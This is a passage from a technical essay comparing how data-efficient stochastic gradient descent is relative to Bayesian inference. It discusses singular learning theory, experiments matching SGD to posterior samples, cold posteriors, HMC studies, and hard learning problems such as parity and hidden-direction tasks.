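The learner with twice as many parameters needs at most a thirty-sixth of the data. The task strongly favours this learner because the right answer is zero for every input, and the network can produce zero in very many ways. Murfet and colleagues found that λ rises as the true function becomes more complicated. Watanabe's bound also shows no advantage for a network with many inputs and only one output. Still, the example shows that two Bayesian learners can differ this much even when they share an architecture. If a brain and a network were both perfectly Bayesian, a thousandfold gap would only require their values of λ to differ by a factor of a thousand.

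The formula λ/n applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas SGD normally ends with one setting of the weights. For the setting that best fits the data, whether or not the prior is counted, Murfet and colleagues give C/n, where C is generally larger than λ in singular models. In small experiments, they kept the early layers that gradient descent had found and averaged over the posterior only for the last one or two layers. Even this partial averaging improved predictions.

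The formula also holds only when n is very large. It predicts that doubling the data halves the excess loss, but in the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the data term takes about twelve times as much data, so the formula evidently doesn't describe pretraining at its current scale. Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) acknowledges that even huge datasets are far from infinite for a deep network. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) begins to address this by extending the theory to finite datasets, though again for learners that average over a posterior.

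### Does SGD prefer the same solutions?

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learners, so it applies to SGD only if SGD also prefers solutions with a small λ. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives a reason it might. Consider a loss of x⁴y² for two parameters x and y. It is zero whenever x = 0 or y = 0, so the perfect solutions form a cross. Moving slightly away from the line x = 0 raises the loss less than moving the same distance from the line y = 0, because x⁴ is flatter than y² near zero. The line x = 0 therefore has more low-loss settings around it and a smaller λ (¼ instead of ½).

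If Langevin dynamics starts on the line y = 0 with a tiny learning rate, the loss is already zero, but the noise keeps the parameters moving. On average they drift towards the crossing point, because the low-loss channel gets wider in that direction. Larsson's calculation suggests that they eventually reach the line x = 0 and stay on it.

His general result supports the same picture for a wide class of losses, although he doesn't prove that the process converges to the one he describes. The result requires noise of equal size in every direction, which real batches don't provide, and a smooth loss, which excludes networks with the common ReLU units. It also doesn't establish how long the drift takes in a large network.

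Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from SGD's own noise. They reject the bowl-shaped minimum for neural networks and model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are roomy and others hard to reach. If the process settles locally, a setting with loss L has a probability proportional to

exp(−γL / D)

where γ is the strength of the pull towards low loss and D measures how freely the parameters move in that region. This is a *tempered* posterior, one that raises the probability of the data to some power β.

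Tempering amounts to counting each example as β examples. In the problem of estimating a mean, a single draw from the tempered posterior has variance σ²/n + σ²/(βn). With β = 1/10, this is eleven times the variance of the Bayesian estimate, so the learner needs eleven times as many measurements for the same accuracy. With a large β, it needs almost no extra measurements. How much more data an "almost Bayesian" learner needs than a Bayesian one therefore depends on β. Hennick and De Baerdemacker add that their theory doesn't fully cover Adam, and that SGD may sometimes never settle.

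*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to the stages of SGD training is still a conjecture. Some work, such as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), avoids this question by taking a point on SGD's path, placing a Gaussian prior around it and sampling the resulting posterior. This can reveal a lot about the network at that point, but it doesn't test whether SGD approximates Bayesian inference, because the posterior would be Bayesian however SGD got there.

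### Adding up the surprises

Bayesian statistics has its own measure of learning speed, the marginal likelihood, which is another name for P(data) in Bayes' rule. Its logarithm splits into one term per example:

log P(data) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Each term scores how well the learner predicts one example from the earlier ones. A learner that predicts well after only a few examples gets a high total. If a coin lands heads ten times, a learner that starts by treating every bias as equally likely gives the flips probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The product is 1/11, a total surprise of 3.5 bits. A learner convinced that the coin is fair learns nothing from the flips and keeps giving heads a probability of 1/2, so its total surprise is 10 bits.

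*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) uses this to connect the marginal likelihood with gradient descent. They draw a model's starting parameters from the prior, train it to convergence on the first few examples, score it on the next one, and repeat with one more example each time. For linear models, under suitable conditions on the noise, gradient descent produces exact samples from the posterior. The same holds for certain infinitely wide networks with a modified training procedure. The average total score is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and averaging the predictions of several models tightens the bound.

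For ordinary networks, Lyle and colleagues offer only a conjecture and some early evidence. They trained several small networks with SGD on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and added up each network's training losses. Networks with a lower sum tended to do better on new pictures, as the conjecture predicts.

Calling this sum "training speed" can be misleading. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports an objection by Lotfi and colleagues that a model can take more steps to converge and still have the higher marginal likelihood if its first predictions were better. Suppose one learner has a surprise of 10 bits on each of its first ten examples and 1 bit on each one after that, while another has 3 bits on each of its first twenty and then 1 bit. The first learner gets down to 1 bit in half as many examples, but its total after twenty is 110 bits, compared with 60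 for the second. The marginal likelihood depends on how good the prior is as well as on how quickly the learner improves.

One-pass pretraining produces such a total automatically, because SGD computes the loss on each batch before the network has trained on it. The sum of these losses is SGD's total surprise on the corpus. A Bayesian learner with the same network and prior would have the lowest possible total on average. The difference would show how many extra bits SGD needed over the whole of training, but finding it requires the network's marginal likelihood, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

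## Experiments that compare SGD with the Bayesian posterior

On small tasks, researchers can sample networks from an approximate Bayesian posterior and compare them with the networks that SGD finds. Both methods use the same examples and nearly the same architecture and prior, so the comparison can show whether SGD itself wastes data.

### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard and colleagues used tasks with two possible answers. In their main experiment, a network learned to tell whether handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset were even or odd. They treated the network's answers to 100 test images as the function it had learned, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

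For each function f and training set S, they estimated two probabilities. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD ends at f, which they measured by brute force:

1. Draw random starting parameters.
2. Train the network until it labels every training image correctly.
3. Record its answers to the 100 test images.
4. Repeat this between 10,000 and a million times, and count how often each set of answers appears.

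The other is the Bayesian posterior. For any function that labels all of S correctly,

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that a network with random parameters computes f, and P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit. Functions that get a training label wrong have a posterior of zero.

Random networks almost never fit 10,000 training images, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the networks with a Gaussian process, in which the outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A random network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider. With a squared-error loss, a Gaussian process has an exact formula for its posterior, and they drew a million functions from that posterior.

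The two distributions were very similar. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, 913 functions appeared in both samples, accounting for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each distribution, and the probabilities of each under SGD and the posterior usually agreed to within a factor of ten. This is close agreement, given that the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about 10^-30.

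SGD's average error on the test images was 1.88%, compared with 1.61% for the posterior draws, so SGD made about 17% more mistakes. If error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, SGD would need about 36% more images to match the posterior draws. The true relationship may be different, but no plausible one would mean that SGD needs thousands of times as many images.

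However, the 1.61% is the error of a typical single draw. A full Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all the functions, which usually works better, but this experiment didn't measure how much better.

Mingard and colleagues found reasonable to strong agreement in three other tasks, mostly using Adam.

| Task | Network | Training examples | Average error with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Fully connected | 10,000 | 2.11% |
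| The same | Convolutional | 10,000 | 2.25% |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDb) | LSTM, an older kind of text network | 45,000 | 4.28% |
| Structure in the ionosphere | Fully connected | 301 | 4.59% |

On the ionosphere data, Adam made fewer mistakes than the posterior draws, which had an average error of 5.41%. When Mingard and colleagues changed the convolutional network's architecture by adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, its error fell to 1.96%. The probability of its most accurate function rose under both Adam and the posterior, which is good evidence that much of the improvement came from the prior.

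### Where the match gets worse

SGD's results depend on the batch size, unlike the posterior. With Adam and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the error on the digits was 1.13% with batches of 32 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%, close to the 2.20% for batches of 128. With a squared-error loss, however, larger batches did better.

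So a developer's choice of settings can more than double the error. If the error falls as 1/√n, the worst of these settings would need 5.6 times as many images as the best to reach the same error. The choice of optimiser mattered less. Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta all gave distributions that correlated well with the posterior, although Adam and Adagrad resembled each other more than they resembled the other two.

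The match was also closer with 20,000 training images than with 1,000, and much weaker when the labels contained errors. After Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, SGD's error rose to 13.4%, while the posterior draws had an error of 5.8%. Functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior draws but only 24.3% of the SGD runs, so most SGD runs found functions that did not appear among the posterior draws.

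They explain this with the volume argument. On clean data, different functions occupy volumes of parameter space that vary by so many orders of magnitude that other influences on SGD hardly matter. Wrong labels make the volumes more equal, so those influences matter more. The stopping rule may also have contributed, since SGD was trained until it fitted every wrong label, whereas the Gaussian-process formula allows for some noise.

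The noisy case may be more relevant to language models. Nobody can predict the next word with certainty, and pretraining never reaches zero error, so the procedure that produced the close match doesn't directly apply.

The method is also limited to small tests, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed. The test sets therefore had at most 100 examples, and each question had two answers. Another limit is that the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, which makes predictions as if its hidden layers were fixed at random values, like the less efficient of Watanabe's two learners. A network of ordinary width can adapt its hidden layers to the data, so its true posterior might be quite different.

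In later work, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, the same group (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) estimated the prior and the likelihood separately for networks that learn Boolean functions, which give a yes or no for each string of bits. The product of the two accurately predicted the functions that SGD found.

They also changed the prior by moving the networks between an ordered regime and a chaotic one. They argue that the networks generalise well because the prior favours simple functions by just the right amount. If there are about 2^K functions that take K bits to describe, and each has a prior probability of about 2^-K, the complicated functions don't outweigh the simple ones just because there are more of them.

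### Guessing until something fits

Some researchers have tested the volume argument more literally. They guess random parameters until a network fits the training data, which gives an exact sample from the posterior, and then compare that sample with what gradient descent finds.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that earlier experiments with conflicting results had used training sets of different sizes. They used a method from physics to estimate how much of a network's parameter space produces each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient learning generalised better than randomly guessing parameters, but its advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew.

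Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved a related result for matrix factorisation, a simple stand-in for neural networks in which a product of several matrices must reproduce the data. Guessing generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as the product gets longer. They believe this is the first proof that guessing can do worse than gradient descent.

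In these cases SGD needs less data than an exact posterior sample, the opposite of what we would expect if SGD were a slow learner. This is consistent with the Bayesian guarantee, which holds only on average over the prior. If real-world problems are simpler than those drawn from the prior, a learner with an extra preference for simple functions can outperform the Bayesian one.

### Cold posteriors

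The strongest evidence against the usefulness of exact Bayesian inference came from Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They compared SGD with an average over many networks sampled from distributions of the form

p_T(θ | data) ∝ p(θ | data)^(1/T)

where T is a temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature is a form of tempering with β = 1/T that sharpens the prior as well, so at T = 0.1 each photograph counts as ten.

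Their main task was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and they used ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network. They sampled the network's weights using a form of Langevin dynamics with momentum. Each run lasted 1,500 epochs. After the first 150, they saved the network at the end of every 50-epoch cycle, then averaged the predictions of the 27 saved networks.

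At T = 1, the average did worse than a single network trained with SGD. It did much better at temperatures below 0.1 and was still better than SGD at T = 0.0001. A text network that classified film reviews as positive or negative did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called these sharpened distributions cold posteriors.

The obvious suspicion is that the sampler was inaccurate, so they checked it in several ways:

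- They generated artificial data from the prior of a small network, which guarantees that T = 1 is best on average. Their sampler did best at T = 1, in close agreement with a more exact method.
- They varied the batch size from 32 to 256. Low temperatures were still better.
- They estimated how well an infinite number of samples would do at T = 1. It still wouldn't match the cold posteriors.

They concluded that the prior was at least part of the cause. They had given every parameter a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1. A typical network drawn at random from this prior put nearly all the photographs into the same few classes, which is a poor starting assumption for a dataset with ten equally common classes. Changing the variance didn't remove the effect.

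One of their experiments, which bears directly on sample efficiency, compared SGD with the T = 1 posterior on smaller and smaller datasets, using the same prior for both. On photographs, the posterior still performed well with little data, while SGD's test loss rose sharply. On film reviews, the posterior's performance fell faster than SGD's. Neither method was consistently better with few examples, and the result seems to depend on how well the prior suits the task.

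### Sixty million epochs

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used far more computation to get closer to the true posterior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the parameters as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. HMC repeatedly gives the ball a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. If it runs for long enough, the accepted points are samples from the posterior.

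Each simulated path on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 small steps, and each step needed the gradient for all 40,960 training images. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains on 512 of Google's AI chips, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240. The experiment took as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD, while Wenzel and colleagues had trained their SGD baseline for 200 epochs.

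The table compares HMC with methods that need less compute, using the same network and data. The agreement column shows how often a method's top answer matched HMC's. For HMC itself, it shows how often one chain agreed with the other two.

| Method | Test images correct | Agreement with HMC | Corrupted images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
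| Average of 50 such networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Langevin dynamics (SGLD) | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |

On ordinary test images, a single SGD network made 60% more mistakes than the Bayesian learner, HMC. To match HMC, SGD would need about 2.6 times as much data if its error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and about four times as much if its error falls as 1/∛n.

Averaging the predictions of 50 SGD networks closed about four fifths of the gap, so most of SGD's disadvantage here came from relying on a single network rather than from finding the wrong sort of network. On the same two assumptions, the average of 50 would need 1.2 to 1.4 times as much data as HMC.

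Methods that matched the posterior more closely didn't always predict better. When Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the test images, for example with noise, HMC was no better than a single SGD network and clearly worse than the other two methods. The Bayesian guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the corrupted images come from a different distribution than the one the network was trained on.

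SGD also did worse here than it normally does because the experiment left out data augmentation, the usual practice of adding flipped and cropped copies of the training images. These copies teach the network that a flipped cat is still a cat. With augmentation and all 50,000 images, Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network got 92.2% right, more than HMC did by sampling the posterior almost perfectly without augmentation.

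### If SGD is Bayesian, why isn't Bayes better?

A commenter on a LessWrong post by Joar Skalse, who worked with Mingard on the 2021 paper, argued from the cold-posterior results that being Bayesian can't be what makes SGD successful. If it were, the commenter reasoned, making SGD more Bayesian should make it work better, but Wenzel and colleagues found that the full posterior did worse than a sharpened version of it.

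One reply is that the premise is weaker than it looks. Izmailov and colleagues got their best results on film reviews at T = 1, where HMC beat both SGD and an average of SGD networks. When they turned off data augmentation in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the cold-posterior effect disappeared. Augmentation shows the network many versions of each photograph, but these count as only one example in the posterior at T = 1. If the extra versions add some information, a lower temperature partly corrects for the undercounting.

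But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues found that low temperatures also helped on the film reviews, where they used no augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues used the same network but gave its parameters a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1. The narrower prior may explain why their results differ, but they also used a different sampler, so it is hard to be sure.

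The likelihood could also be wrong. Suppose a dataset's creators keep a photograph only if three independent labellers agree on its label. That label is then about as informative as three labels, so it should count roughly three times in the likelihood. Counting it three times would look like a cold posterior to someone who assumed one labeller per photograph, but it would be ordinary Bayesian inference with the correct likelihood. Laurence Aitchison developed an explanation of this kind in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020).

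Another possible cause is underfitting, where the posterior gives too little weight to the data. Yijie Zhang and colleagues argue for this explanation in an article included in the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), and they treat cooling as a fully Bayesian remedy.

Another reply in the same LessWrong discussion accepts the experimental results but rejects the conclusion. SGD can roughly follow the network's prior and still have a small extra preference for simple functions. Most of SGD's success would then come from the prior, and exact Bayesian inference would do slightly worse because it lacks the extra preference. This explanation fits the results on random guessing well. It also means that "SGD is nearly Bayesian" and "exact Bayes would do better" need separate evidence.

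### Did the chains reach the true posterior?

Lucius Bushnaq argued on LessWrong that Izmailov and colleagues hadn't really sampled the posterior. He read their paper as finding that Bayesian networks generalise worse than SGD, which he thought could hardly be true, since nothing should beat correct Bayesian updating. He suggested that the chains jumped between regions of parameter space too quickly, and so spent too little time in the large regions, which hold the simple functions that generalise well.

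Bushnaq's evidence comes from a standard test of whether separate chains are exploring the same distribution. The test compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one, and a ratio near 1 suggests that they are. For the networks' predictions, the ratio was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews, but for some individual parameters it was very large. Bushnaq points out that the posterior is a distribution over parameters, so agreement between predictions isn't enough to show that the chains are exploring the same posterior.

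He is right that the test can't prove that the chains found the posterior. If 99% of the posterior lay in a region with a very narrow entrance, all three chains could miss it and still agree with one another. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and that their chains don't mix perfectly in parameter space.

The rest of Bushnaq's argument is weaker. HMC generalised better than SGD on ordinary test images, by 6 percentage points, and failed to do so only on corrupted ones. His own view therefore predicts the main result, and a faulty sampler isn't needed to explain it.

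Disagreement between the chains' parameters is also weak evidence that something is wrong. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 equivalent arrangements, and a chain that visits only one of them can still make perfect predictions. The large ratios also don't fit his explanation. Chains that jumped quickly between regions would tend to visit the same ones and produce small ratios, so large ratios suggest that each chain stayed in its own region.

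If Bushnaq is right that the HMC chains missed the best regions, the true posterior should predict even better than HMC did. SGD would then be further from the Bayesian ideal than the table suggests, so his criticism doesn't support the claim that SGD uses data nearly as well as Bayesian inference does.

### What the word "Bayesian" adds

Some of the disagreement is about words. The title of Skalse's post called neural networks fundamentally Bayesian, and one commenter had expected a very different argument. Another thought the main point was simply that SGD is roughly equivalent to random sampling, and found the Bayesian language distracting.

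Skalse's side replied that the main point was the volume argument, and that calling SGD Bayesian was one way to say that it finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. He had originally wanted to use geometric language and agreed that the Bayesian wording could be mildly misleading.

He also gave a case where the description fails, in which every run starts with all the parameters at zero. With that starting distribution as its prior, a Bayesian learner is certain of one setting, so no data can change its posterior. SGD, however, moves away from its starting point whenever the gradient isn't zero.

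In this narrow sense, "Bayesian" describes which functions SGD tends to find after fitting the data. It doesn't mean that SGD tracks uncertainty or averages over possible functions. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiment, the predictions of a single network trained with SGD were much too confident, while those from HMC were slightly too cautious.

### Sampling larger networks

HMC takes far too much compute to use on a large language model, so researchers have looked for samplers that need less. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describes one that needs a fixed number of gradient calculations and starts its chains from several networks that ordinary training has already optimised. Very large datasets remained a limitation, so *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes a version that works on small batches.

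*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) extends the approach to the Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models. It treats gradient descent as the zero-temperature limit of a posterior sampler. In one experiment, it combines Bayesian methods with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters, to reduce forgetting in Llama 2.

These methods can improve a model's estimates of its own uncertainty, but they are less useful for testing SGD. A chain that starts where an optimiser finished will probably explore the region around that point and may never reach regions that hold more of the posterior. Any agreement between the chain and SGD would then partly reflect where the chain started. A fair test needs chains that start from the prior, as in Bayes' rule, and researchers have so far come close to this only for small networks.

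All these experiments compare SGD with a Bayesian learner that has the network's own prior. Even a perfect match wouldn't settle the larger dispute, because it wouldn't show how well that prior suits the world. In the toy case, SGD could match the even-handed learner perfectly and still need about a hundred times as many answers as the learner whose prior favored a cut-off.

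## Problems on which SGD needs far more data than Bayesian inference

SGD closely matches the posterior on small image and text tasks, but not on every problem. Bayes' rule sets no limit on computation, so a Bayesian learner may compare more rules than any real computer could try, while SGD has to find an answer in a practical amount of time. SGD can therefore do far worse than Bayesian inference on problems that need few examples but an enormous amount of computation.

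Cryptography provides an extreme case. The outputs of a pseudorandom function look like coin tosses to anyone who lacks a short secret key. Suppose the key has 128 bits, and a learner knows the function's design and sees its yes/no outputs for random inputs. A Bayesian learner starts with 2^128 equally likely keys, and each output rules out about half of those remaining, so about 130 outputs usually identify the key. But a computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all.

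If SGD could learn to predict the answers better than chance in a practical amount of time, anyone could train a network on some of the answers, test it on others, and so distinguish the function from coin tosses, which would break the cipher. So if the cipher is secure, neither SGD nor any other practical method can learn the function. A large enough network could compute the function if its parameters contained the key, so the network's size isn't the obstacle. Nobody has proved that secure functions of this kind exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

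### Ten bits among a thousand

Parity is a simpler problem. Each example is a string of 1,000 random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in ten fixed positions is odd or even. The learner has to find the ten positions.

There are about 2^78 ways to choose them. A wrong choice predicts each label correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. The expected number of wrong choices left is about 0.2 after 80 examples and about 0.0002 after 90. A Bayesian learner that considers only rules of this kind therefore needs 80 or 90 examples. But checking every choice would take a computer about 8 million years at a billion choices a second.

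The computation is hard because the learner can't improve a guess one position at a time. A choice with nine correct positions predicts the labels no better than a choice with none.

SGD does get a very faint signal, which Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, worked out as follows:

1. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the label is the product of the ten hidden bits.
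2. Take a unit in the network that is active when most of the bits are +1. The gradient for its weight on a given bit depends on the average of the label times that bit, over the examples that activate the unit.
3. If the bit is one of the ten, it cancels out, because its square is 1. This leaves the product of the other nine. For any other bit, the product has eleven factors.
4. Both products correlate only very weakly with the majority, but the correlation is about 110 times as large for nine bits as for eleven, so the ten hidden bits have larger gradients.

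For 1,000 bits, their formula gives a correlation of about 3 × 10^-12 for the product of nine. The average of n random values of ±1 typically differs from the true mean by about 1/√n, so SGD needs more than 10^23 examples to detect a correlation this small. That is billions of times the number of tokens in the largest disclosed text corpora.

If k of the d bits are hidden, the number of examples needed to find them in this way grows as d^(k−1). Doubling the string length to 2,000 bits therefore multiplies the number of examples by 2^9, or 512, whereas the Bayesian learner needs about ten more examples than before.

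### What the lower bounds assume

This calculation is for one type of unit at the start of training. Statistical-query bounds cover a much wider class of methods, which includes any learner that uses only approximate averages over the data. The learner asks for the average of some quantity and gets an answer that may be wrong by up to τ. As Barak and colleagues explain, each query can distinguish only about 1/τ² of the possible parities from the rest. The number of queries T must therefore satisfy

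T / τ² ≥ c × d^k

where c doesn't depend on d. For ten bits among 1,000, the left side has to be roughly as large as the number of choices, about 3 × 10^23.

If the learner estimates each average from n examples, τ is about 1/√n and 1/τ² is about n. But the learner can use one set of examples for many queries, since the gradient contains a separate average for each parameter. With a trillion parameters, the bound alone would allow SGD to succeed with about 300 billion examples, which is still more than 3 billion times what the Bayesian learner needs.

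The bound assumes that small errors in SGD's gradients could take the least helpful values. Barak and colleagues note that with accurate enough gradients and a very particular network, SGD can solve parities. The bound also concerns learners that must work for any choice of positions, whereas an engineer who knew the positions in advance could build them into the network. Yet *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that gradient methods also struggle in practice with the parity of all the bits, where only one choice of positions is possible.

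Barak and colleagues tested networks on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four of them hidden. Many kinds of network learned the rule within 100,000 updates, at least for some learning rates and random starts. With 32 examples per update, that is up to 3.2 million examples. A Bayesian learner needs only about 20 examples to find four hidden bits among 30, because there are 27,405 possible sets of four.

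The loss usually stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly, but SGD wasn't simply guessing. If it had been, some of the million runs would have solved the problem unusually early, and none did. The weights on the hidden bits were also growing steadily before the loss improved.

### A fast method that beats SGD

Limited computation doesn't fully explain why SGD needs so much data, because without label noise, ordinary linear algebra also solves the problem. Each of the 1,000 positions is assigned an unknown that is 1 if the position is one of the ten and 0 otherwise. Each example then shows whether the sum of certain unknowns is odd or even, which gives a linear equation. Slightly more than 1,000 examples almost always determine all the unknowns, and a laptop can solve the equations in about a billion simple steps. SGD therefore needs enormously more data than a fast algorithm that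 doesn't even use the fact that only ten positions matter.

Label noise removes this advantage, because one wrong label can corrupt the whole solution. If 10% of the labels are wrong, each example provides about half a bit of information, and a Bayesian learner can usually find the positions from fewer than 200 examples. Researchers believe that with noisy labels, every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows roughly as d to a power proportional to k. SGD still works with noisy labels, but it needs more data. It may therefore use close to the minimum possible computation, even though it uses data very inefficiently.

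Reusing examples helps somewhat. When Barak and colleagues made many passes over a fixed training set, SGD could learn with far fewer examples than d^k. For some training set sizes, the network first memorised the examples and learned the rule only much later.

### Finding one hidden direction

A small change in the task can also greatly change how much data SGD needs on a problem that is smoother than parity and perhaps less artificial. In this problem, each input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends only on one weighted sum of them, z. The learner has to find the weights, which define a direction in d-dimensional space.

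A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with the correct one, or about 0.03 when d is 1,000. How quickly SGD can increase this overlap depends on the *information exponent* k, which is the degree of the first polynomial in the sequence z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, … that correlates with the label. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) proved in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that this exponent governs how many examples one-pass SGD needs. The signal in each gradient is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, the overlap starts at about 0.03 and the signal at about 0.03², or 0.001, so SGD needs about a million examples to distinguish the signal from noise.

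The table leaves out constant factors and, in the last two rows, logarithms. The last column gives the *generative exponent*, the lowest information exponent obtainable by transforming the labels.

| Label | Information exponent | Examples for one-pass SGD | With d = 1,000 | Generative exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | d | 1,000 | 1 |
| z² | 2 | d log d | 7,000 | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1 million | 1 |
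| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 1 billion | 2 |

Subtracting 3z from z³ makes SGD need a thousand times as many examples, because it removes the linear trend that SGD would have followed. The number of examples needed in principle stays almost the same, at about d. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that a known method also learns polynomials of this kind from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, by transforming the labels first. So SGD again needs more data than other fast algorithms, as well as more than Bayesian inference.

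SGD uses nearly all of the extra data in the initial search. Ben Arous and colleagues show that once SGD has a clear overlap with the right direction, it needs only about d more examples to finish. This agrees with Mandt and colleagues' result that SGD can be efficient once it has reached the right region.

Their theorem concerns a simplified version of SGD, but *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) also gives a lower bound of about d^(k−1) updates for standard SGD, without the statistical-query assumption. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), smoothing the loss reduces the number of examples needed to about d^(k/2). For d = 1,000 and k = 4, this means a million examples instead of a billion.

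### Using each batch twice

A much simpler change is to use each batch more than once. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, simulated this with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples per batch. With labels z³ − 3z, two updates on the same batch were enough to produce a clear overlap with the hidden direction. SGD with a new batch for each update saw more data but learned nothing.

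The first update adds a little of each input, in proportion to that input's label, to the network's weights. When the same example is used again, the network's output already depends partly on its label. The second gradient therefore includes powers of the label, such as its square and cube, which don't appear when the batch is new.

These powers can restore the missing trend. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y × z is

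3 − 3 = 0

but the average of y³ × z is

945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324

so the cubed label has a straight-line trend that SGD can follow. As with replay in the Atari games, the second look helps because the first update left some of the information unused.

The learning rate also has to be large enough for reuse to help. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that the term with the jth power of the label has a factor of (ηd)^(j−1), where η is the learning rate for the first update on the batch. If η is 1/(100d), the term with the cubed label is 10,000 times weaker than it would be at 1/d, and SGD may need as much data as if it had never reused the batch. With suitable learning rates, reuse reduces the data needed for any polynomial to about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

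Dandi and colleagues found that functions that are even, such as z² and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, are harder for SGD. An even function gives z and −z the same label, so neither the label nor any power of it has a linear trend in z. When the batch size is proportional to d, the number of updates SGD needs to find the direction of such a function grows with d, however often it reuses the batches.

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, studied whether repeated passes over the data reduce the number of examples needed to learn such functions. In their first setting, with z², full-batch training, which uses the whole dataset for every update, needed about d log d examples, the same as one-pass SGD. When they capped the largest values of z², full-batch training needed only about d examples, while one-pass SGD still needed d log d. For d = 1,000, that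 is about 7 times fewer examples, ignoring constant factors, which is much less than the thousandfold saving for z³ − 3z.

They also point out that using each batch twice amounts to using a different loss, and that changing the loss directly can bring the same benefit in a single pass. SGD therefore wastes some data because of how developers set it up, rather than because of gradient descent as such. Pretraining is mostly one-pass and may leave some information unused for similar reasons, but we can't use these formulas to estimate how much, because text isn't Gaussian and doesn't depend on one hidden direction.

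### Typical networks are much easier

In most of these problems, the simple trends that SGD could use to get started are hidden. Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?*, instead tested SGD on randomly drawn problems. They labeled examples with a "teacher", a network with one layer of M hidden units, random weights and a little noise in its output. They then trained another network on these labels, doubling the number of examples until its average error was low enough.

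They varied d and M from 1 to 128. Training with Adam, and choosing the network's width separately for each dataset, they found that the number of examples needed was roughly

n ≈ 1.8 × dM / ε

for the lower of two noise levels, where ε is the excess loss. For the higher noise level the constant was 1.1. Since the teacher has about dM parameters, the amount of data grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters. There was no sign of an explosion like the one in parity learning, although the requirement rose somewhat faster than 1/ε for very small errors.

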